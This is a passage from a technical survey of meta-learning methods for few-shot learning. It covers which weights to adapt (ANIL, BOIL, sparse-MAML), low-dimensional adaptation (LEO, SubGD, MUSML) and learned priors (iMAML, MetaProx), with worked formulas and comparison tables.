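$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} Y.$$

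The two forms are equal, but with 800 features and five images, the first requires inverting an 800 × 800 matrix and the second a 5 × 5 matrix. Because $W$ is an explicit formula, the outer loop can differentiate through it to train the body. The outer loop also learns $\lambda$, and a scale and an offset that turn the regression outputs into class scores.

Here $\lambda$ limits the learner, as a small case shows. Take one support image from each of two classes, with feature vectors of length 1 and a similarity of 0.8. If a query image has similarity $a$ to one and $b$ to the other, the formula gives a difference between the two class scores of

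$$\frac{a - b}{0.2 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the head multiplies a small difference in similarity by five, including any part of it that is due to chance in the two photographs. With $\lambda = 1$, it multiplies the difference by 0.83. For two support images with nothing in common, the denominator would be $1 + \lambda$, so the penalty has the most effect when the examples are hardest to tell apart.

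MetaOptNet keeps the same division between body and head but uses a support vector machine as the head, a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin. A differentiable solver for quadratic programs lets the outer loop train through this head too (*Meta-learning approaches for few-shot learning*, 2023). The choice of solver seems to matter little. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with ResNet-12, a deeper network, *Learning where to learn* (von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) lists 70.9% accuracy for MetaOptNet without its extra regularisation and 70.0% for ANIL. *Training Data Generating Networks* (2020) finds no significant advantage for support vector machines over ridge regression in reconstructing 3D shapes.

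### BOIL: adapting everything except the head

*BOIL* (Body Only update in Inner Loop; Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reverses ANIL by freezing the head and adapting the body. The frozen head amounts to five fixed directions in feature space, and for each task the body has to move each class's features towards the direction that the task's labels assign to that class. The network in the main experiments has 64 filters per layer, so BOIL adapts about 113,000 parameters and ANIL about 8,000.

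They tested the methods within and across domains, using miniImageNet and photographs of car models (Cars) and bird species (CUB). In the main experiments, they used one large inner step, of size 0.5. In an appendix, they repeated some tests with MAML's original network, a step size of 0.01 and more steps. All figures are 5-way 5-shot accuracies in per cent.

| Training → test data | MAML, one large step | ANIL, one large step | BOIL, one large step | MAML, original settings | ANIL, original settings | BOIL, original settings |
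|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet → miniImageNet | 61.8 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 62.6 | 64.4 |
| miniImageNet → Cars | 44.6 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 45.4 | 48.4 |
| Cars → Cars | 53.2 | 62.0 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 68.6 |
| Cars → CUB | 32.2 | 38.0 | 45.9 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.3 |

With one large step, BOIL scores highest in every row, beating MAML by up to 22 points. Under the original settings, MAML gains 16 points on Cars and matches BOIL. Much of BOIL's apparent advantage over MAML therefore came from the step size, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their main settings suit BOIL better. They add that BOIL's best results still exceed the best of the other two methods. This holds for every row here, though trying two settings is a limited search. On 1-shot tasks, BOIL stayed ahead under the original settings too, by 0.1 to 4.5 points.

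The ranking of ANIL and MAML also reverses. ANIL beats MAML in every comparison with the large step but loses in every comparison with the original settings, by about 5 points from Cars to CUB. So whether adapting the body helps or hurts MAML can depend on the size of the inner steps.

A frozen body can match MAML in one paper and an adapting body can do better in another, mainly because the outer loop fits the starting weights to whatever the inner loop is allowed to change. To test the features alone, Oh and colleagues removed the head and classified miniImageNet images by feature similarity. ANIL's body scored 66.1% before adaptation, while BOIL's scored 32.0% before adaptation and 64.6% after it. ANIL learns features that are ready to use, whereas BOIL learns a starting point from which one inner-loop step produces good features. The freezing experiment shows what MAML-trained networks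 rely on, but networks trained another way can rely on something else.

Which weights need to change also depends on the new tasks. Features reused without change are most useful when the new classes resemble the old ones, as they do within miniImageNet. BOIL's lead over ANIL is larger when training uses Cars and testing uses CUB than when both use miniImageNet. But differences between domains cannot fully explain this, because the lead is at least as large when both use Cars.

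The two papers largely agree about the early layers. BOIL's features change mainly in the fourth convolutional layer. When Oh and colleagues let only one layer adapt, accuracy on miniImageNet was 67.1% with the third layer and 66.2% with the fourth, as good as adapting the whole body. It was 54.7% with the first layer and 41.1% with the second.

The number of adaptable weights is again a poor guide to performance, since BOIL adapts 14 times as many as ANIL. Oh and colleagues suspect that the head is the main source of overfitting, but one of their tests casts doubt on this. Starting from BOIL, they gave the head a step size one-tenth of the body's, and accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 66.5% to 38.8%. With equal step sizes, it was 61.8%. If the head were the main source of overfitting, larger steps should lower accuracy further, so the mismatched step sizes may have disrupted training in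 some other way.

### Learning which weights to change

If the best subset varies with the tasks and the step size, the outer loop could choose it. Lee and Choi (2018), in *Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Learned Layerwise Metric and Subspace*, built this into a network they call an MT-net. Each layer multiplies its input by two matrices, $y = TWx$. The inner loop leaves $T$ alone and changes $W$ through a mask $M$ of ones and zeros:

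$$W' = W - \alpha\, M \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_S,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each row of $M$ is all ones or all zeros, so the weights leading into one unit change together or not at all. The network draws the mask afresh for each task, and the outer loop learns the probability that each row is open.

If the mask lets only two of the three rows of $W$ change, $Wx$ can change in only two coordinates. $T$ then maps those two coordinates to a plane that can have any orientation, so the mask sets how many directions the layer's output can move in, and $T$ determines which ones. $T$ also stretches some directions more than others, which changes the effective step size in each.

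Lee and Choi tested the mask and $T$ separately and together on sine waves that varied in frequency as well as amplitude and phase. With ten support points, the mean squared error was 0.71 for MAML, 0.60 with only the mask, 0.56 with only $T$ and 0.49 with both. The mask also lowered the error when the step size was large. At a step size of 1, the error was 5.81 for MAML, 4.15 with $T$ alone and 0.61 for the full MT-net. On 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, the MT-net scored 51.7% against MAML's 48.7%, but the margins of error overlap, and $T$ alone accounts for most of the gain.

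In another experiment, each set of tasks consisted of polynomials of a single degree (constants, straight lines or parabolas). The outer loop let a larger share of the weights change when the degree was higher, although the training loss did not reward freezing weights. Lee and Choi's explanation is that a gradient step in an irrelevant direction adds noise, which raises the query error.

Von Oswald and colleagues' method, sparse-MAML, drops $T$ and gives every weight $j$ its own switch $m_j$. The inner loop updates the weight only if $m_j \ge 0$. The outer loop adjusts the switch by

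$$m_j \leftarrow m_j + c\;\mathbb{E}\big[g_j^{Q}\, g_j^{S}\big],$$

where $g_j^{S}$ is the support-set gradient summed over the inner steps, $g_j^{Q}$ is the query-set gradient after adaptation, and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose that for some weight $g_j^{S} = 0.3$ and $g_j^{Q} = -0.2$. The inner loop lowers the weight, although raising it would reduce the query error. The product is −0.06, so $m_j$ falls, and if most tasks show the same conflict the weight eventually freezes. The rule thus freezes weights whose adaptation helps on the support set and hurts on the query set, which is learner overfitting at the scale of a single weight.

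Sparse-MAML began training with about half the weights frozen and ended with 75% frozen for 5-shot tasks and 79% for 1-shot tasks, most of them in the early layers. It reached 67.0% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, compared with 63.2% for MAML, 61.5% for ANIL and 66.5% for BOIL, though von Oswald and colleagues took the other three figures from earlier papers with different settings. Longer and larger inner steps increased both the share of frozen weights and the accuracy, while MAML benefited less from them, so freezing some weights seems to allow larger changes to the rest.

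The switches helped less with the deeper ResNet-12, where sparse-MAML only equalled ANIL, at 70.0%. A variant that learns a step size of zero or more for each weight reached 73.0%.

A learned subset of weights could be too specialised to the training tasks, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained on miniImageNet and tested on other datasets. With five shots, the best version of sparse-MAML scored 62.0% on CUB and 53.2% on Cars, against 60.9% and 50.6% for BOIL. On 1-shot CUB, BOIL was slightly better, at 44.2% against 43.4%.

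In continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another and the network must not forget old ones, the same switches froze the layers nearest the output most, rather than the early layers. One of these experiments used handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task. The images change between tasks but the ten digits stay the same, so it makes sense for the early layers to adapt. Bayesian shrinkage, a form of learned prior, can also identify which parts of a network are specific to each task.

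### Recent tests in medicine and control

Researchers still often choose by hand which weights to adapt, as in partial tuning of pretrained models such as CLIP. *Few-Shot Left Atrial Wall Segmentation in 3D LGE-MRI via Meta-Learning* (Al-Sanaani, Thornhill and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to outline the thin wall of a heart chamber in MRI scans. The inner loop adapts only the head and the last block before it, partly to reduce overfitting. With five labelled scans, the overlap with expert outlines was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.48 for ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods also differ in how they were pretrained, so the gain cannot be attributed to the choice of layers.

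Sewell, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Operators for Multi-Task Control and Adaptation*, made the direct comparison. A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, in this case a description of a control task to a policy for carrying it out. One part, the trunk, computes a set of basis functions $b_k$ of the system's state and the time. The other part, the branch, reads the task description and produces a coefficient $c_k$ for each. The policy is the sum

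$$\pi(y) = \sum_k c_k\, b_k(y),$$

where $y$ is the state and time. Sewell and colleagues meta-trained one version whose inner loop changes only the branch and another whose inner loop changes everything. They then adapted each to new tasks from a single expert demonstration. The table gives the error relative to the size of the expert's control signal. Its last column is for an operator with ordinary pretraining, adapted only in the final layer of the branch.

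| What differs between tasks | Branch, 1 step | All, 1 step | Branch, 25 steps | All, 25 steps | Ordinary pretraining, last branch layer, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal position, 500 tasks | 0.074 | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.044 |
| Goal position, 50 tasks | 0.083 | 0.129 | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.075 |
| Dynamics of a moving point | 0.255 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.177 |
| Dynamics of a drone | 0.170 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
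| Obstacles | 0.287 | 0.311 | 0.285 | 0.306 | 0.231 |

When the goal moves, adapting only the branch works better than adapting all the weights, because the best control is a fixed linear response to the state plus a term proportional to each of the goal's two coordinates. Three basis functions are therefore enough for every possible goal, and a new goal needs only new coefficients. When the dynamics change, the response to the state changes too. Adapting all the weights then achieves most of the improvement in one step, and adapting only the branch nearly matches it after 25 steps.

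Ordinary pretraining with a very small update beat both meta-trained versions in every row except the moving point's dynamics. Updating all the weights of the ordinarily pretrained operator was riskier. On the goal-position tasks with the larger training set, one step raised the error from 0.048 to 0.080, and after 25 steps it had fallen to 0.065. Overfitting usually gets worse with more steps, so the first step may have been too large.

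Updating only the branch was a clearer disadvantage on tasks further from the training tasks. When Sewell and colleagues moved the drone's goal outside the training region, the two methods with the lowest errors both adapted the whole network. On HalfCheetah robots with varied bodies, the branch-only version soon stopped improving. With one or five demonstrations, meta-trained versions that adapted the whole network did better than ordinary full fine-tuning, but ordinary full fine-tuning had the lowest error with 25 demonstrations and at least 50 steps.

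## Can a task be learned in a low-dimensional space of weights?

Freezing some weights still lets the others change independently. Another way to limit learning is to adjust only a few numbers per task, with each number changing many weights together.

*A Sample Complexity Separation between Non-Convex and Convex Meta-Learning* (2020) gives an example with just two tasks, whose outputs are $w_*^\top x$ and $-w_*^\top x$ plus noise, where $x$ has $d$ dimensions. By symmetry, the best common starting point is zero, which contains no information about either task, and learning from there takes a number of examples proportional to $d$. Knowing the line through $w_*$ and $-w_*$ reduces this to a constant number. If the model is linear in its weights, gradient descent can't achieve this reduction from any starting point. But a two-layer linear network can learn the line when trained with Reptile,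 a simpler relative of MAML.

### How latent embedding optimisation works

Latent embedding optimisation (LEO), from *Meta-Learning with Latent Embedding Optimization*, replaces the line with a learned space of codes. For image tasks, it generates only the classifier's last layer. A 5-way 1-shot task goes as follows.

1. A pretrained network, which LEO leaves unchanged, turns each image into 640 features.
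2. A linear encoder compresses the features of each support image to 64 numbers.
3. A relation network takes every ordered pair of support images, 25 pairs in all, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 64 coordinates. LEO averages the outputs of the five pairs that begin with the image of class $n$, and draws that class's code $z_n$ from the resulting Gaussian. The code for wolves can therefore depend on whether the task also includes dogs.
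4. A linear decoder turns $z_n$ into 640 weights $w_n$. An image with features $x$ gets the score $w_n \cdot x$ for class $n$.
5. The inner loop takes five gradient steps on the codes to lower the support-set loss, and decodes new weights after each step.
6. Optionally, five more gradient steps change the weights directly.

The five codes contain 320 numbers and generate 3,200 weights. During training the decoder also adds random variation to the weights, but at test time LEO uses the means in place of all random draws.

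The outer loop trains the encoder, relation network, decoder and step sizes together. For each task it minimises the query loss plus penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_n \mid S)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) + \gamma\,\lVert z_n' - z_n\rVert^2 + R$$

The $\beta$ term keeps the distribution of each code close to a standard Gaussian. The $\gamma$ term moves the starting code $z_n$ towards the adapted code $z_n'$, which it treats as fixed, so that the encoder learns to produce codes that need less adaptation. A random search over settings chose a $\gamma$ below 0.00001 in every case, so the term probably did little. $R$ penalises large weights in the three networks and correlated rows in the decoder.

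LEO can also generate a whole network. In a regression experiment, a three-layer decoder produced all 1,761 of the network's weights from a code of 16 numbers. Half the tasks were noisy sine waves and half were noisy straight lines. When five support points could fit either a sine wave or a line, different random draws of the code produced both.

### What the code contributes

LEO scored 61.8% on 1-shot and 77.6% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, about 13 and 14 points above MAML. Much of this lead came from differences unrelated to low dimension. LEO used features from a 28-layer residual network pretrained to classify the 64 training classes, whereas MAML trained four convolutional layers from scratch. The final LEO runs also trained on the validation classes.

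A fairer baseline is Meta-SGD, a version of MAML that learns a step size for every weight. Rusu and colleagues ran it on the same features and tested LEO with parts removed. They also used tieredImageNet, a larger ImageNet subset of 608 classes whose test classes come from different broad categories than its training classes. The table gives 5-way accuracies in per cent.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
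|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SGD, steps on weights | 54.2 | 70.9 | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| Generated weights, no gradient steps | 60.3 | 74.5 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Generated weights, then steps on weights | 60.6 | 76.4 | 65.7 | 80.7 |
| LEO, steps on codes only | 61.6 | 77.5 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| LEO, starting code ignores the support set | 61.0 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| LEO, no random draws | 61.5 | 76.5 | 66.2 | 82.1 |
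| LEO, complete | 61.8 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.4 |

Rusu and colleagues credit the low-dimensional bottleneck for the gap between Meta-SGD and the other rows. LEO beats Meta-SGD by 7.5 points on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, but 6.1 of those points appear before any gradient step. They could come from the bottleneck or just from computing starting weights for each task. A version of LEO whose starting code ignores the support set cannot benefit from task-specific starting weights, and it still beats Meta-SGD by 1.5 to 6.8 points. But among versions that start from generated weights, taking gradient steps on the codes beats taking them on the weights by only 0.2 to 1.0 points.

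The algebra of a linear decoder suggests why the codes help. If $w_n = Dz_n$, and all coordinates share a step size $\alpha$, a gradient step on the code changes the weights by

$$-\alpha\, D D^\top \nabla_{w_n} \mathcal{L}_S.$$

This is an ordinary gradient step on the weights, except that the matrix $DD^\top$ first mixes and rescales the gradient and confines it to at most 64 directions per class. This limit barely restricts the learner here because, as with the classifier heads in the previous section, five support images leave only 20 free coefficients and 25 images leave 100, both well below the 320 numbers in the codes. The decoder mainly determines the direction and size of the steps. Rusu and colleagues found that it stretches distances at least tenfold, and that LEO's steps moved the weights further than Meta-SGD's did.

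If the mixing is what matters, it should also work without a bottleneck. *Meta-Curvature* (Park and Oliva, 2019) multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix that is not restricted to a few directions, and keeps the matrix manageable by building it from small factors for each layer. Using LEO's features and the same training and validation classes, it scored 61.9% and 77.0% on miniImageNet and 67.2% and 82.6% on tieredImageNet, about level with LEO on the first and slightly better on the second. Its classifier had an extra hidden layer, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that LEO's level of accuracy doesn't require a short code. Varying the length of the code would have tested its effect more directly, but Rusu and colleagues kept it at 64 for all the image tasks.

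### Do adapted networks lie in a small space?

A short code can work only if the weights that suit different tasks lie close to a low-dimensional surface. *On the Subspace Structure of Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Tegnér, Reichlin and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a surface in networks adapted by MAML. Each regression task was a sum of $N$ sine waves with different amplitudes, with $N$ from 2 to 5. The paper applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the adapted weights. The number of important directions matched $N$, though less clearly as $N$ grew.

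For one-step adaptation, much of this result follows from simple arithmetic. The gradient of a squared error is linear in the support outputs, and here the outputs are linear in the $N$ amplitudes. With the same support inputs for every task, the adapted weights would therefore lie in a flat space of at most $N$ dimensions, whatever the starting point. So the finding is weak evidence about what MAML had learned. On miniImageNet and Omniglot, where no true dimension is known, the estimates were harder to interpret, and on miniImageNet they varied a lot during training.

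Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, found structure that this arithmetic doesn't explain. They used MAML to train small transformers on tasks such as "alternate the tokens 1 and 5", each learned in a single gradient step from 100 sequences. They then added and subtracted the adapted weights. With $\theta_{[a,b]}$ for the weights adapted to alternate $a$ and $b$, the combination

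$$\theta_{[1,5]} + \theta_{[2,6]} - \theta_{[2,5]}$$

gave a network that alternated 1 and 6, although it had never trained on that task. Over 100 such combinations in each of ten transformers, the average match with the intended sequences was 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If this held for every pair of tokens, one vector for each possible first token and one for each possible second token could build all the tasks. With 100 tokens, about 200 vectors would cover 9,900 tasks, which a linear decoder could use. But Tenenbaum and McCoy did not measure the dimension of the space or test whether confining updates to it improves learning. They only speculate that meta-learning steers updates into a restricted set of directions. The additions were also less reliable in some harder cases. For transformers that had to learn whether tokens repeat an odd or even number of times, the best of three ways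 of describing the tasks gave an average match of 0.79. Combining weights adapted from different MAML starting points failed completely, so a decoder built on this structure would work for only one starting point.

### Fitting tasks in a linear subspace

A simpler alternative to LEO skips the encoder and fits each new task directly in a flat subspace found from earlier tasks. Gauch, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Learning by Dimensionality Reduction in Gradient Space*, call their version SubGD. From one set of starting weights, they train a separate copy of the network on each earlier task, with plenty of data, and record the total change in its weights, $\Delta_i$. The matrix

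$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top$$

summarises the directions of these changes over $T$ tasks. They keep its $r$ leading eigenvectors, the columns of $V$, with their eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. A new task then starts from the same weights and takes steps

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, V \Sigma V^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_S(f_\theta).$$

As in LEO, a matrix multiplies the gradient, but SubGD computes the matrix from earlier training runs and needs no outer loop to learn it. It can therefore use MAML's starting weights without altering them, which gives a much cleaner test of the subspace than LEO's ablations do. On sine waves, Gauch and colleagues fine-tuned to convergence from the same MAML starting weights, with and without the subspace:

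| Support points | Mean squared error, ordinary fine-tuning | Mean squared error, SubGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.301 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The restriction cuts the error by more than three-quarters with five points and makes no difference with 20, roughly as we would expect from the trade-off between approximation and estimation error.

Gauch and colleagues also varied the dimension from 2 to 1,761, the full number of weights, using five support points. When all directions in the subspace had equal step sizes, the error was lowest at eight dimensions and rose as they added more. The tasks themselves have only two degrees of freedom, since

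$$A\sin(x - \varphi) = (A\cos\varphi)\sin x - (A\sin\varphi)\cos x.$$

A network whose last hidden layer already computed $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ would need to change only two weights. The eight dimensions therefore reflect both how much the waves vary and how this network represents them.

Reducing the dimension was not enough by itself, since the network did no better in random subspaces of any size tested than with ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing SubGD's matrix with a separate step size for each weight also gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Cutting the dimension to exactly eight was unnecessary when the eigenvalues scaled the steps, as in the formula above. The error then stayed low up to 1,761 dimensions, because directions that earlier tasks had rarely used received tiny steps.

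SubGD also did better than ordinary fine-tuning when adapting models of electrical circuits and river flow. As with the sine waves, these tasks share the same underlying process and differ in a few of its parameters. On miniImageNet, however, SubGD with a subspace of 1,024 dimensions was less accurate than ordinary gradient descent, and the number of directions needed kept growing as Gauch and colleagues added tasks.

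Jiang, Kwok and Zhang (2022), in *Subspace Learning for Effective Meta-Learning*, had more success with images by learning several subspaces. Their method, MUSML, represents a task's weights as $w = S_k v$, where the $m$ columns of $S_k$ span the $k$-th subspace. The inner loop fits the $m$ numbers in $v$ separately in each subspace, and the outer loop learns the matrices $S_k$. For a test task, MUSML uses the subspace with the lowest support loss.

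One experiment used four subspaces and 5-way 5-shot tasks from collections of bird, texture, aircraft and fungus photographs. Of the values of $m$ from one to five, two gave the highest accuracy on new tasks. Even when $m$ was five, the fitted weights lay close to two-dimensional subspaces.

MUSML learns more about a task than these two numbers. Outside the subspace, its classifier averages the features of each class's support images and assigns a query image to the class with the most similar average. The two numbers may also be equivalent to one, because multiplying all the weights of this kind of network by a positive constant barely affects its predictions. Batch normalisation cancels the constant by rescaling each layer's outputs to a standard size, and the cosine similarity between features cancels it too.

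MUSML averaged 66.2% on the 5-shot tasks, compared with 57.8% for MAML. Prototypical networks, which also classify by class averages but adapt no weights, are the closer comparison. They scored 62.3%, 3.9 points below MUSML. MUSML's lead over them was only 1.0 point on 1-shot tasks, perhaps because one image per class is too little to choose a subspace reliably. Some of the lead may also come from MUSML's larger store of shared knowledge, since its four two-dimensional subspaces require eight vectors, each with as many entries as the network has weights. When Jiang and colleagues tested the 5-shot networks on three other image datasets, the lead over prototypical networks fell to 1.3 points.

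## Can a learned prior limit the learner without removing parameters?

A learned prior limits how far the weights move from their starting point, whereas freezing a layer or confining updates to a subspace limits the directions in which they can move. The prior's effect is easiest to calculate for a single weight.

### One weight and five examples

Suppose a weight varies between tasks around a mean $\theta$, with variance $v = 0.1$. For a new task, the learner has $n = 5$ measurements of the weight, each with noise of variance $s^2 = 1$. Their average $\bar{y}$ has an expected squared error of $s^2/n = 0.20$. If everything is Gaussian, the best estimate mixes this average with the starting value:

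$$\theta' = (1-w)\,\theta + w\,\bar{y}, \qquad w = \frac{v}{v + s^2/n}.$$

Here $w = 0.1/0.3$, so the data get one-third of the weight. If the true value lies at a distance $r$ from $\theta$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 r^2 + w^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} = 0.444\,r^2 + 0.022.$$

When tasks vary as the prior assumes, $r^2$ averages 0.1 and the error is 0.067, one-third of the error from using the data alone. The table compares this estimate with a weight that adapts freely and a weight frozen at $\theta$.

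| Examples | $r^2$ | Free | Frozen | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.017 |

The prior helps as long as $r^2$ is below $2v + s^2/n$. With five examples, that means $r$ below 0.4, or a true value within two prior standard deviations of the mean. Beyond that the prior increases the error, and at $r = 1$ it more than doubles it. This harm fades with more data, because $w$ rises to 0.91 with 100 examples, whereas the error from a frozen weight does not shrink.

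The prior can also have the wrong variance. If the weight varies between tasks with variance 1, a learner that assumes 0.1 has an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for one that assumes the correct variance. Assuming too large a variance is safer, since the error then never exceeds 0.20, the average error with a free weight.

Statisticians add up the values of $w$ to get a model's effective number of parameters. Thirty independent weights with $w = 1/3$ count as ten effective parameters, although all thirty can move. Similarly, fine-tuning a large vision model can change its weights very little even when all of them are free to move.

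### Early stopping as a prior

A few steps of gradient descent have nearly the same effect as a penalty. If the loss is half the mean squared error, each step of size $\alpha$ covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining distance to $\bar{y}$. After $k$ steps from $\theta$, the weight on the data is therefore

$$w = 1 - (1-\alpha)^k.$$

Four steps of size 0.1 give $w = 0.34$ and, if the prior is right, an expected error of 0.067. After a hundred steps, the starting point has almost no effect and the expected error is back at 0.20.

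With many weights, the two methods differ slightly. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $h$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ moves the weights a fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of the way to the least-squares fit. Gradient descent with very small steps moves them a fraction $1 - e^{-th}$ of the way, where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. For $\lambda = t = 1$, the fractions are 0.09 for ridge regression and 0.10 for gradient descent when $h = 0.1$, and 0.50 and 0.63 when $h = 1$. Both methods move the weights least in the directions about which the examples contain the least information.

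*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that the similarity holds for any set of inputs. When $t = 1/\lambda$, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. When each method uses its best setting and the errors are averaged over possible true weights, the ratio is at most 1.22. The proof covers only linear regression.

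### MAML as hierarchical Bayes

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, make the Bayesian reading of MAML exact for linear regression, where $k$ gradient steps from $\theta$ lead to the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$. In the one-weight example, the variance of that prior is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left[(1-\alpha)^{-k} - 1\right].$$

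Four steps of size 0.1 imply a variance of 0.105, close to the true 0.1, and ten steps imply 0.37. With more weights, each direction has its own variance. Unlike the variances of an ordinary prior, these depend on the task's support inputs.

In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the shared parameters $\theta$ define a distribution from which each task's weights $\phi_i$ come, and those weights in turn generate the task's data $D_i$. One way to learn $\theta$ is to maximise the probability of all the data,

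$$\prod_i \int p(D_i \mid \phi_i)\, p(\phi_i \mid \theta)\, d\phi_i.$$

This is called empirical Bayes because the prior comes from data. The integral averages over all the weights a task might have, which is impractical to compute for a neural network. On this reading, MAML replaces the average with the single set of weights that the inner loop reaches, and uses the query examples to measure how good those weights are. The correspondence is looser for nonlinear networks, because the prior is only implicit and the inner loop may not reach the most probable weights.

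Grant and colleagues also tried a better approximation to the integral, which fits a Gaussian around the adapted weights. It reached 49.4% accuracy on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, against 48.7% for MAML, a difference within the 1.8-point margins of error. Training took nine hours instead of five. The Bayesian reading is more useful for explaining why MAML resists overfitting than for improving its accuracy.

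### An explicit penalty

The number of steps is an awkward way to set the width of a prior. A hard task may need many steps to fit at all, and MAML has to store every step in order to differentiate through them. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, therefore add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$ to the support loss and let the inner loop run towards the minimum. Their method, implicit MAML or iMAML, gets its outer-loop gradient from the end point alone:

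$$\left(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}_S(f_{\theta'})\right)^{-1} \nabla_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_Q(f_{\theta'}).$$

The inverse matrix describes how far the solution moves when the starting point moves. Along a direction in which the support loss has curvature $c$, the matrix multiplies the gradient by $\lambda/(\lambda + c)$. In the one-weight example, $c = 5$ if the loss is half the sum of squared errors, and the correct prior corresponds to $\lambda = s^2/v = 10$. The factor is therefore 2/3, which equals the share of the estimate that comes from the starting value. When the support set almost completely determines a weight, the factor is close to zero, so the task has little influence on the starting point.

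iMAML's clearest gain is in memory. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, MAML filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 inner steps, while iMAML's memory use did not grow with the number of steps. On 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, iMAML scored 49.0% with gradient descent and 49.3% with a more powerful optimiser, both within the margin of error of MAML's score. iMAML has to approximate the inverse matrix, and according to *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026), the resulting errors make it numerically less stable than the version of MAML that drops second derivatives.

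Jiang, Kwok and Zhang (2021), in *Effective Meta-Regularization by Kernelized Proximal Regularization*, the team that later developed MUSML, work out when an explicit penalty should help. They consider linear regression with fewer examples than weights. Let $\nu_j$ measure how strongly the support inputs vary along direction $j$, and let $r_j$ be the distance between the starting point and the truth in that direction. Gradient descent run to convergence has an expected squared error of $s^2/\nu_j^2$ there, and the penalty changes this to

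$$\left(\frac{\lambda\, r_j}{\lambda + \nu_j^2}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2\nu_j^2}{(\lambda+\nu_j^2)^2}.$$

With $\nu_j^2 = 5$ and $\lambda = 10$, this is the one-weight formula again. If the labels contain no noise, the penalty can only increase the error. Neither method moves the weights in directions that the support inputs do not cover, so the error there is the squared distance from the starting point to the true weights. With five examples and hundreds of weights, most directions are uncovered, and a good starting point matters more than the choice of $\lambda$.

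Their method, MetaProx, applies the penalty to functions instead of weights. A shared network turns each input into features $z$, and the outer loop learns a function $g$ of those features that serves as the centre of the prior. The inner loop then looks for a function close to $g$ that fits the support set. The solution has the form

$$f(z) = g(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, K(z_i, z),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures the similarity between two feature vectors and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the features of the support examples. For squared error, the coefficients $a_i$ come from ridge regression on whatever $g$ gets wrong. Setting $g = 0$ gives the ridge version of MetaOptNet, which makes it possible to test the learned centre separately. The table gives mean squared errors on sine waves, where "noisy" means label noise of variance 1.

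| Method | 2-shot | 2-shot, noisy | 5-shot | 5-shot, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.24 | 1.91 | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| iMAML | 1.12 | 1.84 | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge ($g = 0$) | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| MetaProx | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Most of the improvement over MAML is already present with $g = 0$. Both kernel methods adapt only the mapping from the last 40 features to the output and solve for it exactly, so they restrict dimension as well as distance. The learned centre removes almost half of the remaining error in the noisy 2-shot case. It also reduces the error in estimating the tilt of a face from photographs of new people, from 0.021 to 0.012.

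With the four-layer network, MetaProx scored 52.4% on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, compared with 50.1% for the best version of MetaOptNet. In this experiment, $g$ used the average features of each class's support images, so it was not strictly a prior. The two methods also used different loss functions.

### A separate width for each layer

A single $\lambda$ treats all weights alike, although some parts of a network may need to change much more than others. Chen, Friesen and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Meta-Learning with Shrinkage*, divide the network into modules, usually its layers, and learn a prior variance $\sigma_m^2$ for each. The inner loop minimises

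$$\mathcal{L}_S(f_{\theta'}) + \sum_m \frac{1}{2\sigma_m^2}\lVert \theta'_m - \theta_m\rVert^2.$$

A module with a variance near zero hardly changes, so the designer can freeze it afterwards. The method becomes iMAML if all modules share one fixed variance, and MAML if the variances are infinite.

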